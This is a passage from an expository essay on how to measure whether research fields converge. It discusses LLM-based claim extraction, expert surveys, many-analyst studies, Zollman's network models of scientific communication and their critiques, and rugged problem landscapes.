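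The opposite error is to count one idea several times because people express it differently. Pauling and Mulliken used different vocabularies for theories of the chemical bond that turned out to be complementary. In mathematics, too, differently worded proofs may use the same strategy. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked language models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models always gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs. Kirsten and colleagues therefore count distinct strategies and ignore differences in wording. To apply this method to a research field, someone would first have to decide which arguments count as distinct.

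### Extracting and grouping claims

Wright and colleagues tried to avoid both errors in their study of language models' answers by comparing claims. Their method had three steps:

1. A language model splits each text into single claims, three sentences at a time.
2. An embedding model finds the six earlier claims most similar to each claim.
3. Another model checks whether the claims imply each other. If they do, they go into the same group.

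Two statements count as the same claim only if each implies the other. "Salt raises blood pressure in all adults" implies "salt raises blood pressure in older adults", but not the reverse, so they count as separate claims. Embeddings serve only to find candidate matches, which greatly reduces the number of comparisons.

The groups were more coherent than those based on embeddings alone, with an average rating of 4.17 out of 5 compared with 3.48. But the method also left out more claims that belonged in a group. Of the ungrouped claims that Wright and colleagues checked, 13.8 per cent should have been in the group under examination, compared with 0.4 per cent for the embedding method. Leaving equivalent claims separate makes a collection look too diverse, while merging different claims makes it look too uniform. A language model gave the ratings, and its coherence scores had a correlation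 of 0.68 with human scores.

Smaller models gave more diverse answers than larger ones, and access to web pages increased diversity, as measured by the effective number of claims. The average similarity of whole answers showed neither effect, nor most of the increase in diversity over time. GPT-5 gave more diverse answers than the earlier GPT-4o by both measures, but the average similarity fell by only 0.2, which is hard to interpret, while the effective number of claims rose more than fivefold.

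Language models can now do much of the work that Gläser and colleagues thought impossible for scientific papers, and cost is no longer a serious obstacle. Wright and colleagues made about 744 million comparisons and estimated that using GPT-5 for them would have cost $44,640. A field with 10,000 papers and 50 claims in each would need about 6 million comparisons, which would cost roughly $360 at the same rate, plus the cost of extracting the claims.

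Applying the method to a field's literature would be harder in other ways. An analyst would need:

- full texts, because abstracts leave out many claims and most of the evidence for them;
- a record of who holds each claim and how firmly, since papers also state hypotheses and repeat opponents' views in order to reject them;
- the conditions of each claim, such as whether it concerns mice or people;
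- experts to check a sample of the results, because a model that handles general topics well may still confuse two similar drugs;
- samples with equal coverage for each period.

Even a complete list of claims could miss a shared assumption, such as the adaptationism Lloyd found in explanations of the female orgasm, if nobody had written it down. An analyst could ask a language model to infer such assumptions from researchers' arguments, but the researchers would have to confirm that they rely on them.

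## Asking experts about their assumptions

The direct way to find out whether researchers rely on an assumption is to ask them. Surveys can uncover views that never appear in print, including how confident researchers are in the theories they use. But whoever writes the questions has to think of the assumption first, and researchers cannot report an assumption they have never noticed. Another approach is therefore to give many teams the same data and compare how they analyze it.

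### Physicists on quantum mechanics

Physicists who use quantum mechanics make the same calculations but disagree about what the equations describe. In 2025 the journal *Nature* e-mailed a survey to more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved the theory, and also invited people at a meeting marking the theory's centenary to take part. Gibney (2025) reports in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* that 1,101 people answered, a response rate of about 7 per cent at most. Those who replied may care more about the question than other physicists do.

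The Copenhagen interpretation, which says a particle has no definite properties until someone measures it, was the most popular answer, with 36 per cent. Another 17 per cent chose epistemic approaches, which say the theory describes only information. The many-worlds interpretation, which says every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, got 15 per cent. The remaining respondents chose less popular theories or suggested their own. If each category counts as one type, the inverse Simpson number is about 5, which means the answers are about as diverse as five equally common ones.

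Publications would hardly show this division, because experimenters can report a result without choosing an interpretation of quantum mechanics. Respondents who chose the same interpretation did not always agree on its assumptions. Among supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, 63 per cent thought that the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum state, is only information about probable results, while 29 per cent thought it represents something real. Only 24 per cent of all respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct, rather than adequate or useful.

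Robert Spekkens, who studies the foundations of quantum theory, told Gibney that the philosophy behind Copenhagen has become so normal that it seems like no interpretation at all. That would make it a background assumption. Almost half of the experimental physicists favoured Copenhagen, compared with 33 per cent of theorists and 20 per cent of those who had researched foundations or philosophy. Perhaps people abandon Copenhagen when they examine it, but those who already dislike it may also be more likely to study foundations.

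### Philosophers and packages of beliefs

The PhilPapers Survey, run by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, covers many issues at once. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it, each answering at least 50 of the 100 questions. Almost 80 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that there is an external world we can know about. Atheism was favoured by 67 per cent, and moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, by 62 per cent. Respondents were more divided on whether abstract objects such as numbers exist, with 42 per cent saying no and 38 per cent yes.

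Asking experts several questions can show whether they judge each one separately. If their answers to one question predict most of their other answers, they may have adopted the whole set from a teacher or a school of thought. In that case, their errors are probably correlated too, and agreement on ten questions is little better as evidence than agreement on one.

Suppose 100 researchers study a disease, and 60 of them think it is mainly genetic. The table shows invented answers to three other questions.

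| Question (invented data) | "Yes" among the 60 | "Yes" among the other 40 | Wrong guesses without the first answer | Wrong guesses with it | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a vaccine prevent most cases? | 6 | 34 | 40 | 12 | 70% |
| Are mice a good model of the disease? | 48 | 12 | 40 | 24 | 40% |
| Should journals require open data? | 42 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 0% |

If you had to guess each person's answer about vaccines, you would do best to guess "no" every time, and you would be wrong about 40 people. If you knew who thought the disease was genetic, you would guess "no" for them and "yes" for the others, and be wrong about 12. That removes 28 of the 40 errors, or 70 per cent.

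People who think a disease is genetic have a good reason to doubt that a vaccine would prevent it, so the link between those two answers isn't evidence of a package of assumptions. The link with mouse studies is more suspicious, because nothing obvious connects the two questions. An analyst would repeat the calculation with each question as the predictor, then shuffle the answers to see how well they predict each other by chance. This method can't detect a package that the whole field shares. If all 100 researchers trusted mouse studies, the analyst could guess every answer to that question correctly without knowing the other answers, so there would be no errors to remove.

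Bourget and Chalmers (2013) reported in *What do philosophers believe?* that a few underlying components predicted much of the variation in philosophers' answers to their first survey, held in 2009. The 2020 answers seem less closely related. No single answer explained more than 3.5 per cent of the variation in the others, and the ten most useful answers together explained 11.9 per cent. These figures depend heavily on which questions the survey includes, but they suggest that a philosopher's view on one issue is a poor predictor of their views on most others.

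### One statement for thousands of scientists

A long questionnaire puts many people off. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, instead ask scientists to respond to a single statement, which takes about ten seconds. The method has four steps:

1. Recruit a coordinator at each institution, usually a philosopher of science.
2. List the institution's scientists from public web pages, using fixed criteria such as a university post and a doctorate.
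3. Have the coordinator send each of them a very short e-mail with a personal link.
4. Record each answer, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with the person's institution and broad field but no name.

In June 2023 the team invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, and 6,807 (33.9 per cent) answered. Comparable surveys had response rates of between 7 and 25 per cent. Of the respondents, 93.2 per cent agreed that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Physicists agreed at almost the same rate (93.5 per cent), so a lack of expertise does not explain why overall agreement was not higher.

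Wording explains some of the disagreement. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78 per cent agreed with the statement in the first survey. The team later asked scientists there, in Spanish, whether they agreed that "scientific evidence shows us" that a virus causes the disease, and 142 of 143 did. Some may have found the first statement's phrase about reasonable doubt awkward in Spanish. Others may have thought the first survey was testing their philosophical care, since the coordinator had introduced herself as a philosopher.

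Because of such effects, Vickers and colleagues treat 93 per cent as a baseline. They would count about the same score on a similar statement about climate change as a solid consensus. This assumes that wording distorts results by about the same amount in different surveys, which the Argentine result gives some reason to doubt.

Agreement also depends on how long the survey stays open. It was 95.2 per cent among the first 4,505 people, which means only about 89 per cent of the 2,302 later respondents agreed. If the scientists who never answered resembled the late ones, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91 per cent. Agreement also fell in a 2024 survey of astrobiologists, from 89.7 per cent after two days to 86.5 per cent at the end, when 44.6 per cent had answered. Surveys with low response rates may therefore overstate consensus.

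The network has since grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers. Linköping University (2025), one of its members, reported that the organisers were still looking for permanent funding.

### Who answers and what they will say

Any survey of a field has to define who counts as a member. Vickers and colleagues prefer a broad definition, because people have used the idea of a "true expert" to exclude important voices, and a small circle of specialists can be an echo chamber. But only specialists can say what they assume in their own work, though they may have chosen their speciality because of their views. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion who gave a definite answer were theists, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers.

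Surveys of current members also miss people who have left. A survey of current AI safety researchers, for example, would probably leave out Émile Torres. Suppose 70 of a field's 100 researchers accept a theory and 30 reject it. If half of the dissenters leave, support rises from 70 per cent to 82 per cent (70 of 85), so the field's conclusions converge without anyone changing their mind. To detect this, surveyors could look for former members in old author lists and conference programmes.

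Surveying the same people twice helps distinguish changes of mind from changes in a field's membership. Among philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020, most shifts were under two percentage points. On whether some knowledge is independent of experience, these philosophers moved slightly towards "no", while the other respondents at comparable departments moved towards "yes". Younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey seem to account for much of that difference.

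The order of questions can matter as well. Philosophers were asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Among those who gave a definite answer, the share who favoured diverting it was 89 or 78 per cent, depending on whether they had already considered pushing a man off a bridge to save five. The choice of answers can also force people into positions they don't hold. Bourget and Chalmers accept in *Editors' thoughts* that their options often overlapped or left out possible views. *Nature* had to publish a correction because its survey had combined two different interpretations of quantum mechanics, many worlds and consistent histories.

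Some people say in public what they do not quite believe. Vickers and colleagues quote the American geologist Arthur Mirsky, who overstated his opposition to continental drift to needle its supporters. Anonymity helps, but respondents may still give the answer they think is expected of them. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking scientists both what they believe and what they think most colleagues believe. A large gap could mean that many scientists privately doubt a claim but think their colleagues accept it. Bourget and Chalmers ran a similar check in their first survey and found that philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about how common different views were in their profession.

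When everyone in a field accepts an assumption, asking experts about their evidence may be more useful than asking about their beliefs. A survey of cytologists in 1955 would have shown a consensus that humans have 48 chromosomes, but asking how many they had counted in their own preparations could have uncovered the unpublished counts of 46.

### Many teams with the same data

In a many-analyst study, organisers give several teams the same data and question, let each choose its own analysis, and compare the results. The teams' choices can reveal differences in method that a survey would miss. In the first such study, 29 teams tested whether football referees were biased against darker-skinned players, and their results ranged from modestly negative to strongly positive. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that in a later study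 of brain images, no two of 70 teams prepared the data the same way.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to find out where such differences come from. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams received survey data from 31 countries, submitted a plan before running their analysis, and knew they would be co-authors whatever they found.

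The 71 teams with numerical results estimated 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17 per cent were significantly positive, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all:

| Conclusion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
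| The hypothesis is wrong | 54 | 60.7% |
| The hypothesis is right | 23 | 25.8% |
| These data cannot test it | 12 | 13.5% |

Breznau and colleagues identified 166 choices the teams had made, such as which countries to include, and tested how well the 107 most common explained the results. The recorded design choices explained 2.6 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most 1.2 per cent, and 95.2 per cent remained unexplained.

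The other 95 per cent may still be explainable. The effect of one choice probably depends on many others, and 71 teams are too few to test all the combinations. Even in the 2,304 models that the researchers simulated as a benchmark, 23 choices explained only about 16 per cent of the variation.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because they could combine different measures of immigration with six measures of support, covering areas from housing to unemployment. If immigration reduced support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions, two teams could get different results and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate the common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

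Engzell's objection probably accounts for some of the spread in the estimates. But teams also differed in how they interpreted their results. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so teams seem to have had different standards for what counts as support. These standards are background assumptions, and a reader of only one team's paper would have nothing to compare them with.

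If the teams had all reached the same result, this would have shown that the result did not depend on their choices of method, but any flaw in the data would still have affected all of them.

### Whether teams found what they favoured

Before analysing the data, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues found no significant relation between these views and the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, argued that this analysis hid the effect of the researchers' views by holding the teams' methods constant. If supporters of immigration choose methods that favour positive results, comparing only teams with the same methods removes that effect.

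In their reanalysis, 11.9 per cent of the estimates from anti-immigration teams were significantly negative, compared with 2.8 per cent from pro-immigration teams. The average estimates differed by only 0.033 on a standardised scale, but the gap grew to 0.085 after adjustments, mainly for the researchers' disciplines. Five methodological choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but attributed them to questionable modelling decisions. They argued that a coding error had effectively removed 80 estimates that contradicted the claim, all from four teams. Including these estimates made the effect statistically insignificant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that each of these teams was the only one in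 its disciplinary category, so the model had no other team to compare it with. Auspurg and Brüderl also tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the effect was insignificant in 81.

Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error, that nothing in the criticism required them to correct their conclusions, and that they had already acknowledged the small sample. Even if there was no error, a result that depends on how one classifies four teams is weak evidence of bias.

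The study is also weak evidence against bias because so few participants wanted stricter immigration laws. Borjas and Breznau wrote in City Journal that fewer than one in ten did, while half wanted looser ones. A better test would recruit similar numbers from each side. In a field where nearly everyone holds the same view, the organisers would have to recruit some analysts from outside the field.

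## The argument that less communication helps a field

Measuring a field's convergence can't show whether the field would have learned more if its members had stayed divided. Philosophers have mostly studied this question with models, where they can change who hears about whose results and keep everything else the same. Some of these models suggest that a field can reach the truth more reliably when its members know less about one another's work.

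### Why some researchers should pursue the less promising theory

The argument starts from a puzzle in Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Kitcher imagined that at noon on 23 April 1787, an experiment by the chemist Antoine Lavoisier slightly shifted the evidence against phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to give off. Before noon, the evidence supported the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49. After noon, these values were reversed. If every chemist had worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have switched as soon as they heard the result, leaving nobody to see what the phlogiston theory could still explain.

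The field as a whole does better if its members work on different approaches. Suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem that only one of two approaches can solve. On the evidence, approach A has a 70 per cent chance of being the right one and approach B has a 30 per cent chance. Each researcher who works on the right approach has a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. If all ten choose A, the chance that somebody solves it is 0.7 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 70 per cent. If six choose A and four choose B, the chance is about 97 per cent.

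A desire for credit can produce nearly the same division. Suppose the first person to solve the problem gets all the credit. While all ten researchers work on A, each has about a 7 per cent chance of getting it. Someone who moves to B would have a 15 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.5), with no competitors there. People keep moving until seven are on A and three on B, when nobody can gain by switching. Although each researcher is pursuing only their own credit, the field then has a 96 per cent chance of success.

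Kitcher and Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, argued that the custom of rewarding whoever succeeds first has this kind of effect. The blog post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* compares it to a market in which people invest labour in neglected ideas that seem plausible.

### Zollman's model

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), objected that Kitcher's solution has scientists working on theories they believe are wrong. He proposed that a field could keep its division of labour even if everyone pursued the theory that seemed best to them, as long as they didn't all see the same evidence.

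Zollman adapted a model by two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they all know, and a new method, whose success rate is uncertain.
2. Each starts with a random belief about the new method and uses whichever method looks better.
3. Each sees the results of their own trials and those of their neighbours in a network.
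4. They update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem and choose again.
5. The process ends when everyone uses the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

Work on the old method provides no information about the new one, so if everybody wrongly abandons the new method, they will never discover the mistake.

In Zollman's first example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both get a discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If all four hear both results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence falls to 46 per cent, and nobody uses the treatment again. This happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). But if the most optimistic researcher had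 known only one of the results, their confidence would have been about 56 per cent, and a second round of trials might have corrected the mistake.

The four researchers consider only whether the treatment is better or worse. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman let researchers consider every possible success rate from 0 to 1. A beta distribution, Beta(α, β), represents each researcher's belief, and its mean, α / (α + β), is the researcher's best estimate of the success rate. After s successes in n trials, the belief becomes Beta(α + s, β + n − s).

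Suppose everyone knows that the old method works half the time, and a researcher starts with a Beta(3, 2) belief about the new one, with a mean of 0.6. The researcher tries the new method ten times and succeeds three times. The belief is now Beta(6, 9), with a mean of 6/15 = 0.4, so the researcher returns to the old method. But the new method may still be better. If its true success rate is 0.55, ten trials will produce three successes or fewer about one time in ten.

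If everyone sees this result and no others in the same round, everyone will drop the method. Zollman drew the starting values of α and β at random between 0 and 4, so the most optimistic researcher starts with an α of 4 and a β close to 0. Three successes in ten trials reduce even this researcher's estimate to 7/14, or 0.5, which is no better than the old method.

Now suppose the researchers form a ring, and each sees only the results of the two people next to them. Someone on the far side doesn't hear about the bad result and goes on using the new method. If it does well there, their neighbours will take it up, and then their neighbours' neighbours. When good results reach the researcher who gave up, two batches of ten trials with six successes each will turn Beta(6, 9) into Beta(18, 17). The estimate is then 0.51, so the researcher tries the method again.

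Zollman calls what the ring preserves transient diversity: researchers keep using different methods for long enough to test them, and then agree.

### What the simulations found

Zollman compared three kinds of network: the ring, which he calls a cycle; the wheel, a ring in which one member also exchanges results with everyone else; and the complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results. He ran 10,000 simulations for each kind and size. At every size, researchers in a ring were the most likely to settle on the better method, followed by those in a wheel and then those in a complete network.

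A misleading result from the person at the centre of the wheel reaches everyone, but having a central person doesn't explain why some networks did worse, because the complete network has no central person and did worst. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people. The best predictor of success was the proportion of possible links that were present, and networks with a lower proportion did better. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference.

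New methods were most likely to be abandoned when few researchers used them. When only one of six researchers still used the new method, it was almost three times as likely to have no users in the next round in a complete network as in the most reliable network. Researchers who had seen more of one another's results had less extreme beliefs, so one more disappointing result was enough to change their minds.

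Less connected networks were more reliable, but researchers in complete networks reached the right answer much sooner because good results also spread faster there. If the old method is better, researchers in any connected network will eventually settle on it, so having fewer links only delays them. A field can't know in advance whether a new method is better than the old one. If most new methods are worse, restricting contact will usually just waste time.

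Strong initial beliefs can also keep a method in use. Someone who starts with Beta(300, 200) has the same estimate of 0.6 as someone with Beta(3, 2), but three successes in ten trials lower the first person's estimate only to 0.594. When Zollman allowed α and β to be as high as 3,000, the three networks did about equally well. With higher limits, the complete network did best, because its members had enough information to overcome their initial beliefs.

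Either sparse contact or extreme beliefs could preserve diversity long enough to be useful, but together they preserved it for too long. With both, many of the ring and wheel networks still had not agreed on a method when the simulations ended after 10,000 rounds.

### How well the ulcer case fits

Like Miller, Zollman uses the example of peptic ulcers, which researchers long blamed on acid rather than bacteria. In 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer appeared to refute the bacterial theory when he reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people. He had used a stain that does not show *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that scientists now regard as the main cause of ulcers. In Zollman's account, the study convinced nearly everyone, and because so few people kept looking for bacteria, nobody corrected the mistake until the 1980s. Zollman concluded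 that Palmer's study had been "too influential".

However, most researchers seem to have lost interest in bacteria before Palmer's study appeared. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. The search may have missed some papers on bacteria, especially those in other languages, but these seem unlikely to account for so large a difference.

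Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline of the bacterial theory. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. From the 1940s, surgeons had some success with an operation that reduced stomach acid. Many doctors blamed stress, particularly after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. By then, researchers were also considering several causes that might act together, whereas the researchers in Zollman's model choose between two separate methods.

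The failed attempts to reproduce the early results could still fit the model if news of them discouraged everyone from studying any kind of bacteria. But nobody has shown that this happened, or that doctors who had heard less about the failures would have kept studying bacteria.

The model also differs from Palmer's case in the source of the error. In the model, a good method looks bad because of an unlucky run of trials, and more trials will eventually correct the impression. Palmer's stain would have missed the bacteria however many samples he examined. Isolated research groups that all used it would have made the same mistake, so separation would have helped only if it had led some of them to try a different stain.

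Communication could also have exposed the error. Palmer cited a 1940 study that had already pointed out that some stains were unsuitable. Radomski and colleagues argue that a widely read study reaches more people who might notice its flaws. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. So research on the better treatment had not stopped completely, but other doctors did not learn from it.

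Radomski and colleagues doubt that a better example will be easy to find. It would have to show a field giving up a good theory mainly because misleading results spread widely, not because of dogmatism or bias. Scientists also neglected Mendel's genetics and Wegener's theory of continental drift for a long time, but neither case seems to meet this condition. More often, some scientists reject the misleading results, and the field remains divided without anyone restricting communication.

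### When the advantage disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's versions, the old method succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each researcher carried out 1,000 trials per round. This is a very hard problem, because about 46 per cent of such batches from the new method will contain fewer than 500 successes, making it look worse than the old one.

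When the new method's success rate was 51 per cent, ten researchers in a ring were less than 2 percentage points more likely than ten in a complete network to find the better method. At 52.5 per cent and above, there was no difference. At 52.5 per cent, only about one batch in 20 is misleading, and colleagues' results easily outweigh it.

The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring reached the right answer in 100 per cent of simulations and the complete network in 99.12 per cent. But the ring took about 100 times as long, averaging 1,977 rounds compared with 20 for the complete network.

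Zollman wrote in 2007 that the three networks ranked in the same order for any setting of the parameters. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw that order reverse, so less communication may still have an advantage too small for their simulations to detect. But the advantage was noticeable only when the group was small, each round produced little data, or the methods had very similar success rates.

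They found the same pattern in a related model by Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld, in which researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. When 5 per cent of choices were exploratory, a ring did better than a complete network, but when 35 per cent were, the complete network did better. Both differences shrank when it was easier to tell which method was better.

Rosenstock and colleagues point out that sharing less might help only when data are scarce, so researchers would be ignoring good data when they have the least to spare. It would make more sense to share everything and require more evidence before abandoning a method.

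Very hard problems may be common at the frontier of research, where a new drug is often only slightly better than an old one and trials are small. Nobody has measured how often real fields have all the features the effect requires. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore became less confident that the effect matters in practice, but they did not rule it out.

### Three meanings of communication

Other models give different advice about communication partly because their authors mean different things by the word. Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025), compared three meanings in a single simulation:

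- direct sharing, in which researchers pass on their raw results;
- averaging, in which they move their beliefs towards the average belief of their neighbours;
- testimony, in which they say only whether they think a hypothesis is true.

Assaad simulated ten researchers, each with two to eight neighbours, trying to find out whether a hypothesis was true. Each researcher received one new piece of evidence in each of 100 rounds. Assaad varied the proportion of evidence that pointed to the truth between 51 and 90 per cent, and included a group that did not communicate.

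When the researchers interpreted evidence correctly, direct sharing gave the most accurate beliefs, followed by averaging, and both did better than no communication. Testimony did worst, and groups that used it sometimes became certain of the wrong answer even though most of the evidence was right.

Testimony can outweigh evidence. Suppose 60 per cent of the evidence points to the truth. A favourable result then multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The researchers in Assaad's model give a neighbour's opinion the same weight as one result, so a researcher who hears from eight neighbours that the hypothesis is false divides the odds by 1.5⁸, or about 26. The neighbours repeat their opinions every round, and a researcher who is persuaded then also tells others that the hypothesis is false.

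The biologists who gave up on their liver-cell counts of 46 chromosomes were in a similar position, because they knew mainly the conclusions of their colleagues' work. Seeing their colleagues' slides might have helped them more than hearing less from them.

Assaad also tested researchers who gave every result slightly too much or too little weight. When the evidence was weak, averaging worked best because it cancelled out some of these biases. Direct sharing did worse than no communication. If only 51 per cent of the evidence points to the truth, a favourable result should multiply the odds by 1.04. A researcher with a bias of −0.05, the middle of Assaad's range of negative biases, multiplies them by 0.99 instead. A favourable result therefore makes this researcher less confident in the hypothesis, and sharing more results leads to the wrong answer faster.

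Assaad concludes that communication generally helps, as long as people share more than a yes or no. In Zollman's model, sharing does harm only by leading researchers to abandon a line of research and so stop learning about it. That cannot happen in Assaad's model, where researchers receive new evidence whatever they believe, so Assaad's result does not refute Zollman's. Assaad also averaged the results over networks with different numbers of links, so they show whether communicating is better than not communicating, but not whether a ring is better than a complete network.

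The two models seem to apply to different kinds of research. Astronomers who share data from a general survey of the sky receive evidence about many theories, including those they doubt. Doctors learn how well a treatment works only if somebody uses it, so the danger Zollman described is more realistic for them.

### Other ways to keep rival approaches alive

Restricting communication is only one way to prevent researchers from abandoning a theory too soon. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) compared the mechanisms that produced transient diversity in models and asked which of them a real field should encourage.

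| Mechanism | How it preserves diversity in the models | Wu and O'Connor's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Less communication | Misleading results reach fewer people | Usually too costly, but useful for independent checks |
| Stubbornness, or a mild preference for evidence that fits one's beliefs | People keep testing theories that others have given up | Too risky to encourage, because stronger forms can divide a field permanently |
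| Moderate distrust between social groups | Each group is slower to adopt the other's conclusions | Recruit people from different groups, but do not encourage distrust |
| A dominant group ignores a marginalised one | The dominant group has less evidence and explores for longer, and the marginalised group learns from everyone | Unjust, so draw attention to the marginalised group's work |
| Companies keep their results secret | Other researchers have less evidence and explore for longer, but only the companies benefit fully | Require companies to share their results, perhaps after a delay |
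| Funders support less promising theories | Some researchers always test them | Promising, especially where a few funders can coordinate |

Funding comes closest to what decision theory recommends for someone who must choose repeatedly between uncertain options. A simple strategy is to usually choose the option that looks best and occasionally try the others. A field could do the same by paying a few laboratories to work on the less popular options and report their results to everyone else.

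In the earlier example, a complete network abandoned a new method because three successes in ten trials had lowered estimates to about 0.4. Suppose a funder had paid five laboratories to keep testing it, with ten trials each. If the true success rate is 0.55, the expected total would be 27.5 successes in 50 trials. That would raise an estimate based on Beta(6, 9) to about 0.52, so one average round would be enough to revive the method without anyone hiding a result.

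Real funders would find this harder, because experts disagree about which theories are promising and reviewers tend to prefer familiar ones. Wu and O'Connor suggest rejecting clearly weak proposals and choosing among many of the others by lottery, perhaps with better odds for approaches reviewers prefer. They also think funders should compensate researchers who take on unpopular work, because those researchers are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it.

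Diversity can also be harmful. Patients suffer if doctors keep testing a treatment that is clearly worse, and medical ethics allows a trial only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Companies can exploit disagreement too. The tobacco industry, for example, funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

Wu and O'Connor accept that temporary isolation can be useful as a check. Four teams imaging a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio observatories, used different methods and did not compare results until each had produced its own image. They worked separately to protect themselves from one another's mistakes, not to keep an unpopular theory alive. Because the isolation was short and ended with a full comparison, they avoided most of the delay that researchers in Zollman's rings faced.

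Wu and O'Connor note that their advice relies heavily on models with a fixed list of options. In some fields, one discovery makes others possible. A drug that works poorly alone might work very well combined with a treatment that nobody has invented yet. Researchers might then have good reason to keep studying the drug even after establishing that it is worse than its rival, which calls for more diversity than Zollman's model suggests.

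Zollman's position has become more qualified. In 2007 he recommended isolated individuals "when we want accuracy above all else". In his 2025 overview, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, he writes that "there is not a simple relationship between network structure and belief". He accepts that diversity matters little when problems are easy, and that restricting information slows agreement and can polarise a community. He still thinks models and experiments consistently show that diversity helps with difficult problems. However, he cites an experiment by Mason and Watts as one in which limited information helped, while Wu and O'Connor cite it as evidence that less connected groups generally do worse.

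## Experiments on connected and divided groups

The experiment by Mason and Watts, which Zollman interprets one way and Wu and O'Connor interpret the opposite way, is one of several in which researchers gave groups of people a puzzle and controlled who could see whose answers. Sometimes the well-connected groups did better, and sometimes the divided ones did.

Most of the puzzles have many possible solutions, each with an exact score, so chance can't make a better solution look worse. That can happen in Zollman's model, where researchers have only two methods and may get an unlucky run of trials with the better one. The risk with these puzzles is that everyone adopts a fairly good solution and never finds a much better one.

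### Rugged landscapes

A landscape is the set of all possible solutions to a problem, with each solution's score as its height. Two solutions are neighbours if a single change turns one into the other. In a rugged landscape, many solutions are better than all their neighbours, but few of these local peaks are the best overall.

Suppose doctors can give patients any combination of three drugs, and patients' health afterwards has these scores:

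| Drugs given | None | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Giving no drugs is a local peak, because each drug alone makes patients worse. A doctor who starts there, changes one drug at a time and keeps only improvements will never discover that all three together work best. A doctor who starts with drug B has a lower score but can still reach the best treatment. Adding either A or C improves the score and leads to the best treatment, while stopping B leads to the local peak. If this doctor tries one of the three changes at random, the chance of ending up at the best treatment is two in three. If the doctor instead hears that colleagues score 5 with no drugs and copies them, the chance falls to zero.

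In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this process with groups of 100 problem-solvers, called agents. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf, 2014) describes the model. Each solution is a string of N ones and zeros, each standing for one decision. An agent can copy a better solution from another agent it is linked to, or change a random digit in its own. Each solution's score comes from an NK landscape, in which K sets how many other decisions affect the value of each decision. With K = 0 the landscape has a single peak, and with K = N − 1 it is as rugged as possible.

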